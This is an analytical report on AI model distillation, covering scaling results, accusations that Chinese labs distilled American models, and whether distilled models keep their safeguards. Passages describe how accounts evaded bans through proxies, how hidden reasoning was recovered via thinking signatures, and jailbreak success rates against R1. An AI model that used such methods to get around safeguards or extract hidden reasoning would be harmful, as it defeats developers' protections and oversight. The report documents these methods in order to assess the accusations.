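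The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about ten points of its teacher on all three tests. It also easily beat the model that had learned by trial and error over more than 10,000 training steps. So for a small model, copying a strong reasoner can take less computing power and give better results than learning to reason independently.

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse in science and programming, so its competition score doesn't make it the better model overall.

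DeepSeek's student models had better training material than the imitation models of 2023. They learned from full reasoning traces, which DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers, and from nearly thirty times as many tokens. Their base models were also newer. The two studies can't separate the effects of these differences, but both found that distillation works best on specific skills. An outsider who can't see the traces should expect worse results than DeepSeek's.

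Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a general rule. Working mainly at Apple, they trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how badly each model predicted ordinary English text. They found that this formula predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

Lₛ = Lₜ + g × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

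Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ the teacher's. Nₛ is the number of parameters in the student and Dₛ the number of tokens it trains on, while A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the data. The student's loss therefore gets closer to the teacher's as the student grows and trains on more text. The teacher's size affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss.

The factor g contains the surprise:

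g = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ/(d₁Lₒ))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Lₒ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training, and the remaining letters are other positive constants. As the teacher improves, Lₜ falls but g rises, because a very strong teacher is harder for the student to imitate. Past some point the rise in g outweighs the fall in Lₜ, and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

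Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training if a teacher already exists and the amount of data and computing power used to train the student is not too large. With enough of both, ordinary training always catches up. If the developer must first train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better choice.

A company distilling a competitor's model is in the favourable position, since someone else has paid to train the teacher. But these experiments used the teacher's full probabilities throughout pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Fine-tuning on a competitor's text is a different process, so the formula is at best a loose guide to it.

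### What the student's developer still has to do

Distillation gives a company the teacher's outputs, but not its weights, chips or training software. The company still needs a base model, which it must either train at great expense or download, and machines to fine-tune it on. In Interconnects, Lambert describes buying outputs as a shortcut to more computing power, because the teacher's owner runs the expensive model and the customer pays by the token. This helps a company that is short of chips, but the company still has to turn the resulting dataset into a model.

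Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to replace. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to each question, a program checks them, and each answer i gets a score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. The method changes how often the model produces its own answers, so another model's answers are of little use at this stage. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power. Interconnects has compared the published recipes of the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and both use several kinds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

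DeepSeek also showed that a model can learn to reason without copying reasoning traces. Its R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME competition problems through reinforcement learning alone. The base model could have picked up some reasoning from AI-written text on the internet, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small Qwen maths model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The Qwen model reached 22.3%, which was higher than the ordinary fine-tuned version's 7.9% but far lower than R1-Zero's score. Its release date rules out copied reasoning traces, but its pretraining data could still have included ordinary ChatGPT answers.

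It is less clear whether a student can overtake its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's ability was roughly a ceiling, which makes sense for pure imitation because the student can't discover where the teacher is wrong. Yet in some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student had a lower final loss than its teacher, even though the second term of their formula is always positive. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was also ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, and Lambert credits much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

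The White House memo of April 2026 stated that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example. By July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was a bigger example. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for it, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

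Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and nobody has shown that Opus 4.8 was K3's teacher. Still, a developer that combines distilled data with a large base model and its own reinforcement learning doesn't face the same limit as one that only imitates another model.

### How much it adds to Chinese models

Every estimate of distillation's effect is indirect. A proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says this won't happen soon because no outside analyst has the base model, the distilled data or the company's other training data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

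The main attempt to quantify what distillation can do is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asks whether distillation could make up for having less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Judging by the Qwen students in DeepSeek's experiment, it saves several times the pretraining compute on the science test, but hundreds of times or more on an easier maths test. Epoch AI found this spread suspicious and looked for broader evidence:

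- Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so this is an upper limit on the benefit.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, but people preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Other benchmarks show a wider gap.

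Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. A fourfold saving, for example, would leave a 2.5-fold gap. The guess seems reasonable, but it relies on analogy. None of the examples involves a Chinese company distilling an American model, and they measure different things, tokens in one case and parameters in the other.

Lambert is more sceptical. When Anthropic published its accusations in February, he judged that DeepSeek's share of the exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the much larger amounts attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training, but he wouldn't call them crucial.

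Thompson argued that distillation was taking place during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert replied that distilled data is most useful for a first round of fine-tuning, when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field such as research-level physics. He says the long process of filtering and reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to use the newest models as teachers and sometimes do better with a smaller one, which is consistent with the capacity gap.

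Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and Chinese developers get much of the same quality from American models for far less. If Chinese developers lost access to those models, they could hire Chinese experts, or have their own models generate many answers and keep the correct ones. Both would be less efficient, but Beren doesn't think either would hold them back much.

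CNAS concludes the opposite, partly from Lambert's own numbers. It notes that the alleged campaigns collected far more text than DeepSeek needed to fine-tune R1. It also argues that capable firms in a highly competitive market wouldn't make such an effort without some benefit, and that China's industry for expert-written data is relatively undeveloped. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September and called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, adds that the benefit can accumulate, because a better model is a better starting point for developing the next one.

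The argument from effort is weaker than it sounds, because if outputs are as cheap as Beren says, a company could sensibly buy many of them for a modest gain. The point about China's data industry is stronger, though Beren admits to not knowing how large that industry is. The two sides disagree about how quickly Chinese developers could replace the American data, and the public evidence doesn't yet settle the question.

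### Is 300 billion tokens a lot?

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the alleged campaigns with. The accusations count exchanges, each made up of a prompt and a response. Two of the counts are 150,000, which is Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek, and 151 million. Suppose that an average exchange has 2,000 tokens:

150,000 × 2,000 = 0.3 billion tokens

151,000,000 × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

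These can be compared with two sets of training data. The first is the pretraining corpus for DeepSeek's V3, which has the same base model as R1. It had 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *AraReasoner* (2025), a study of reasoning models in Arabic. The second is the set of samples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 and its small students. It had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all.

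| | 150,000 exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange | 0.3 billion | 302 billion |
| Against a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 0.002% | 2% |
| Against the 4.3 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set | 7% | 70 times as many |
| Against the 804,745 samples in the fine-tuning set | 19% | 188 times as many |

Both amounts look trivial compared with the pretraining corpus, but the smaller one is a useful supplement to the fine-tuning set, and the larger one is enormous relative to that set.

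The pretraining comparison is the right one for the claim that a Chinese company has in effect copied an American model. Two percent of a corpus can't replace the broad knowledge that a model gets from the rest. But the comparison is a poor guide to whether the data improved a particular skill. DeepSeek's own fine-tuning set was only 0.03% of 15 trillion tokens, and it made small Qwen models strong at math. Compared with that fine-tuning set, 151 million exchanges would be more than anyone is known to need.

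The assumption of 2,000 tokens matters too, and it may be low. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is how he got 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Epoch AI's estimate of 100 billion for MiniMax alone implies just under 8,000. With Lambert's range, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, or 35% to 87% of R1's fine-tuning set. On volume alone that is hard to call negligible. (CNAS gives the size of R1's set as 6.4 billion tokens, which doesn't match DeepSeek's table, but its conclusion would be the same with 4.3 billion.)

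Lambert could fairly answer that volume is a crude measure. Some of DeepSeek's exchanges were grading tasks, and others look like small experiments. Researchers have also found many cases where a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. The calculation gives an upper limit on how much training data a campaign could have produced, but does not measure the quality of that data.

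### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" American companies' protections against uses such as bioweapons development and hacking. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026), says more cautiously that such models may inherit capabilities but lose the guardrails. Neither cites a test to support the claim.

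The reasoning is plausible. Some protections are filters and account checks that a company runs alongside its model, and a student model can't copy these from the model's text. Others are refusals trained into the model. A student can copy those only if its training data includes them, and someone collecting solutions to maths and coding problems will collect very few refusals.

The most direct experiment suggests the opposite. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, since the models also learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does. But the conversations were general, and the test measured offensive language, not help with weapons or hacking.

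DeepSeek's own safety tests of R1 are more worrying. The company put 1,120 sensitive questions to several models, and then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the percentages it found unsafe:

| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
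| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with an external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

The filter works well, but people who download R1 get only the weights and would have to build a filter themselves. R1 is therefore much easier to misuse than the American models in the table.

These figures don't show that distillation made R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks. V3 and R1 share a base model, and V3 resisted jailbreaks far better, so the weakness probably came from the later training that turned the base into R1. By DeepSeek's account, that training relied on its own reinforcement learning and on traces from its own models. Even if it also used some outputs from American models, the figures can't show what those outputs contributed.

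People also deliberately remove safeguards from models of every origin. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced the ancestry of modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that 57% descended from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Most of the Chinese ones came from Alibaba's Qwen, which people seem to modify mainly because it is so widely used. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, whether or not its developer distilled anything. Anthropic says the danger multiplies when a distilled model's weights are public, and that part of its warning has better support than the claim about distillation itself.

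## What is the evidence that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs distilled American models?

In January 2025, DeepSeek was the only company accused of distillation. By September 2026, American companies and agencies had accused eight Chinese companies. Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers' own records of who queried their models, which they have described publicly but not released. The evidence is good for the 2026 distillation campaigns but much weaker for R1, the DeepSeek model over which the argument began.

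### The first accusations

R1 alarmed American companies because it reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's models and DeepSeek seemed to have spent very little on it. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", but he published none of it. The Cipher Brief noted that Microsoft was meanwhile offering R1 to its cloud customers.

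The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said in an April report that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful" distillation to create its model. The committee's main source was the industry. American companies told it that they had "high confidence" in the accusation, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025). CyberScoop reports that industry leaders also described DeepSeek employees using aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts.

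The most specific evidence was a statement from OpenAI that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees got around the guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning. In the passage Calcalist quotes, OpenAI said such outputs "can be used" for distillation, but did not say that DeepSeek had used them to train R1. OpenAI could see the questions sent to its models and the answers they returned, but not what DeepSeek did with those answers.

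Researchers without access to the logs could establish less. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), an assessment from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, considered whether DeepSeek might have stolen a model's weights instead of distilling it. It could not rule this out but called it unlikely, because the files are massive and there were no secondary signs of a theft. To detect distillation, it suggested comparing two models' language for traces of one in the other. That could work in principle, but a model can also pick up ChatGPT's habits from ordinary web pages.

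### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek made roughly this point in its own defence. *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, along with the referees' questions and the replies. DeepSeek wrote that the pretraining data for R1's base model came from web pages and e-books. It said some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during pretraining, and told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

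One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's data. But he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's recipe suggested that it worked well enough without that data. DeepSeek's experiments with pure reinforcement learning also support that conclusion.

The denial covers only the reasoning examples that went into R1. It does not explain what DeepSeek employees were doing with OpenAI accounts. Both companies could be telling the truth, because the employees might have extracted reasoning to compare it with their own model's, to run small experiments, or to train another model. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

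In a February 2026 memo to the same House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, this time to train R1's successor. According to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party routers, which hide where a request comes from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The reported parts of the memo don't include the number of exchanges. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

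By this time people in Washington were treating the original accusation as settled. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of the time when Chinese companies "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that its own 2025 report had concluded that DeepSeek probably created R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. But the committee had based that conclusion largely on what American companies told it, so repeating it added no new evidence.

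Google also reported distillation attempts that February. According to Lawfare, Google described one attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries. Lawfare's summary does not link the attack to any particular lab, so it is not evidence against a named company.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is less than 1% of the total. DeepSeek was the best known of the three, and news coverage typically gave the combined figure right after a list of the labs that began with DeepSeek, as Fortune (2026) did.

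Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the requests came through proxy services. These are businesses that open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. Anthropic says it matched accounts to companies by comparing internet addresses, payment details and the metadata attached to requests, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same users. It describes the evidence against each lab separately:

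- DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers.
- The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted the timing of its public product plans. Anthropic was watching the campaign as it happened, and when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

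Much of the traffic from a lab's staff might be ordinary programming work, since programmers everywhere use Claude, including those in China, who have to go through a proxy. Anthropic says it could tell the purpose from the content of the prompts. It says hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, and that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek's accounts also asked for harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents. It is hard to see why anyone would want those in bulk except to train a model to avoid the subject.

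The accuracy of the totals is less clear. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic had to decide which requests belonged to which lab, and it hasn't published its rules or an estimate of its errors. The one sample prompt it published was an approximation.

### Two counts for Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the state-run Global Times when that newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm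 lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert quoted there in Alibaba's defence, Tian Feng, used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

Anthropic gave a much bigger number in September, when its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic calls this the largest distillation attack it has measured.

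The two counts can't be added together because both cover the period from 1 May to 5 June. Suppose the exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly over its 45 days. Then the 36 days that overlap would account for

28.8 million × 36/45 ≈ 23 million exchanges

That leaves about 128 million exchanges for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the June letter. The higher average is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. On these assumptions, the total from 22 April to 31 July would be about 157 million.

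Either the campaign grew more than threefold after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic from May that it had missed, or both. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account on a proxy network can't always be tied to one lab.

### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5?

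Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and a week later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology to make it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that US officials said Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Several outside experts called the accusation political or reckless.

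Xian's dates omit Fable 5's first launch, on 9 June. The model was available until 12 June, when the US government restricted it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Even with those few extra days of access, nobody could have pretrained K3 on Fable 5's outputs in the time available. But Moonshot could have used them in a late round of fine-tuning, which needs far less data and can be quick. The joke is therefore a good argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but not against the idea that Fable 5 improved K3.

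The public evidence for even the smaller claim is poor. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but gave no details. Anthropic, the alleged victim, does not make the claim in its own September report. It describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and says that the vast majority of requests in the one Moonshot episode it describes in detail went to Opus. The only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, which gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. The agencies may know something that Anthropic chose not to publish, but for now the best-known accusation against Moonshot has less support than the accusation that it distilled Opus.

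On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### Seven labs

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and is the fullest account any accuser has published. The table gives its counts. The daily averages assume each campaign ran for the whole period stated.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | What Anthropic says it did |
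|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Also passed customers' requests to Claude, and extracted hidden reasoning |
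| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Extracted reasoning, then used Claude to clean it up and to grade answers |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No count | | | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | No count | | | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

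In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At July's average rate, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to generate that many.

Much of this traffic may never have become training data, though. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu made over 3 million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

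The September evidence is also better than anything before it in that it may show what happened to the outputs, which OpenAI couldn't see in 2025. Several of these companies used Claude to do the engineering as well. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then start and monitor training runs. Alibaba used it to help develop its infrastructure for building models. If that is right, Anthropic could see parts of the training process in its own logs, and its claim that Alibaba's transcripts went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 may rest on more than a guess from the traffic.

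The report also describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. Claude's replies contain a coded reference to this reasoning, called a thinking signature, which lets the system retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation. Both companies saved the signature, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Anthropic's effort to hide the reasoning strengthens the case for calling the extraction trade-secret theft.

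The cases against MiniMax and Xiaomi involve more inference. MiniMax's shell company sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations, but companies also resell American models in China for profit. Anthropic suspects that a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was meant to attract foreign programmers whose sessions Xiaomi could then replay, though it says only that this "may" have been the intention.

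### What the three agencies published

In an advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless.

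The document lists the American models that each company allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted. It also describes how the companies spread their requests over many accounts and switched routes when blocked. It accuses StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven. It also covers models from Google and xAI, so the agencies must have drawn on more than Anthropic's reports.

But some of the advisory's best details had already been published. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts asking a model to imagine its reasoning both appear in Anthropic's February announcement. SecureWorld notes that the advisory cites industry disclosures for the networks of tens of thousands of accounts. Where the agencies are repeating a company's claims, they aren't independently confirming them.

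The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company might make that effort for a modest gain if outputs are cheap. The agencies do not compare distillation with the rest of the companies' work, and the advisory's sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot give no count of exchanges for any individual company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

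The agencies also call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It is incomplete, as DeepSeek wrote in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. But the agencies do not estimate what the distilled data cost. The figure is also for a model released in December 2024, when, by their account, the campaign they describe had only just begun.

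### The DeepSeek list and the calendar

The easiest part of the advisory to check is its list of twelve American models, which the NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, but both names also cover later versions. The table therefore shows the earliest DeepSeek release that could realistically have used each American model. The release dates are from the developers' announcements.

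| Model on the list | Released | Earliest DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | The original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | The original V3 and R1, or the R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
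| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, with about two weeks to spare |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, with two weeks to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

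At least nine of the twelve models came out after the version of R1 that caused the alarm, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train it. If "R1 and V3" means the whole families, DeepSeek could have used most of the nine to train later versions. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek can't have distilled them by then, whichever of its own models it was training. Either the agencies' dates or their list of models is wrong. Perhaps the agencies listed every model that DeepSeek's accounts had used up to the end of 2025, and somebody attached the wrong dates.

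The list does not include o1, the OpenAI model known for reasoning before R1 came out, although OpenAI complained to the House committee that DeepSeek had extracted reasoning. The older models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, have no hidden reasoning traces to extract. DeepSeek could have used their ordinary answers, but the list does not support the claim that R1 learned to reason from OpenAI.

The list for Moonshot also has oddities. Two of its 18 entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and its nickname "Nano Banana", are the same model, though CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported 18 different models. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is a model whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on it, so training on its outputs would not normally be misconduct.

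These mistakes are a good reason not to rely on the advisory for any particular link between an American model and a Chinese one, but they don't show that DeepSeek and Moonshot are innocent. They look like mistakes made by people copying model names out of logs or code, which would mean that there were logs to copy from.

### How well supported is each claim?

Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu almost certainly distilled American models in 2026. Anthropic's account of each is specific about methods, accounts and dates, and the agencies name all four. OpenAI separately accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot. For the accusations to be wrong, Anthropic would have to have invented or badly misread an enormous amount of traffic. The companies' silence is only weak evidence, since a firm that reached Claude through fake accounts for innocent purposes would also prefer not to discuss it. The case against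 MiniMax is nearly as strong. Only Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, and only the agencies accuse StepFun. For the original R1, the evidence is OpenAI's statement that employees extracted reasoning, while DeepSeek denies that it trained R1 on any. That is enough for suspicion but not for a finding, although the House committee made one.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the labs broke the terms of service, because that claim doesn't depend on what anyone did with the outputs. Anthropic bars companies in China and their foreign subsidiaries from using Claude, so a lab that gets in through a proxy has broken the rules before it trains anything. SenseTime is a partial exception because it bought transcripts from vendors and may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for those conversations. By Anthropic's account, some proxy services also paid with stolen credit cards or used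 stolen login keys. The published evidence does not establish whether the labs knew this.

The evidence that distillation explains the Chinese labs' success is weak. Anthropic wrote in February that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and in September that its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected. It published no results from that research. Anthropic also has a stake in this claim, which it uses to argue that export controls on chips are working better than they seem to be.

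The timing also fits the claim poorly. SCSP, a Washington think tank that worries a good deal about distillation, charted the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. So China did most of its catching up before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and fell back somewhat while they were under way. Earlier distillation could have gone unnoticed, and the gap also depends on when American companies release their models, so the chart can't prove that distillation made no difference. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Distillation may be contributing more in 2026, when the campaigns are far larger and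 K3 is only 5 points behind Fable 5.

**No accuser has published evidence that the Chinese state directed the distillation**, and the agencies don't claim that it did. They write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence analysis, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 80%, and a government can be aware of something without ordering it. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory. Others have been less careful with the distinction. In its April 2026 memo, as quoted by Lawfare, the White House blamed entities "principally based in China", but Axios called them "China-backed actors" in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

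The Chinese state is interested in the technique. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling the reasoning of frontier models. Some covered how to avoid detection, and much of that work came from researchers affiliated with the army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers concern what state researchers want to do, and are not evidence that anyone instructed Alibaba or DeepSeek.

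Anthropic's September report suggests that the Chinese state was not directing these operations. Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude from many users, including one whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese army. That user was analysing surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek also secretly forwarded work for a Chinese police force. A government directing these operations is unlikely to have wanted its military and police data sent to an American company. The firms seem much more likely to have been cutting corners to save money and improve their models, without telling the state's own users where their data was going.

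## How does a leak come to be described as an attack by a rival state?

Ding copied Google's files to start a business, and the Chinese labs seem to have distilled American models to save money and improve their products. American officials have described both as part of a contest between states. They began early, in Ding's case before anyone had alleged that he meant to help a government. Thefts between American companies have led to similar criminal charges, and in one case to a longer prison sentence, but to much less talk of national danger.

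### From a breach of terms to a national threat

When the FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, he faced only theft charges. But in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Attorney General Merrick Garland already warned of risks to national security, and his deputy, Lisa Monaco, spoke of a race. The case had gone through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint unit of the Justice and Commerce departments that works to keep critical technology away from hostile states, so its officials had reason to see the theft as a national security threat from the start.

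Google, whose files were stolen, was more restrained and mentioned neither China nor an AI race in its comment on the verdict, published in Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*.

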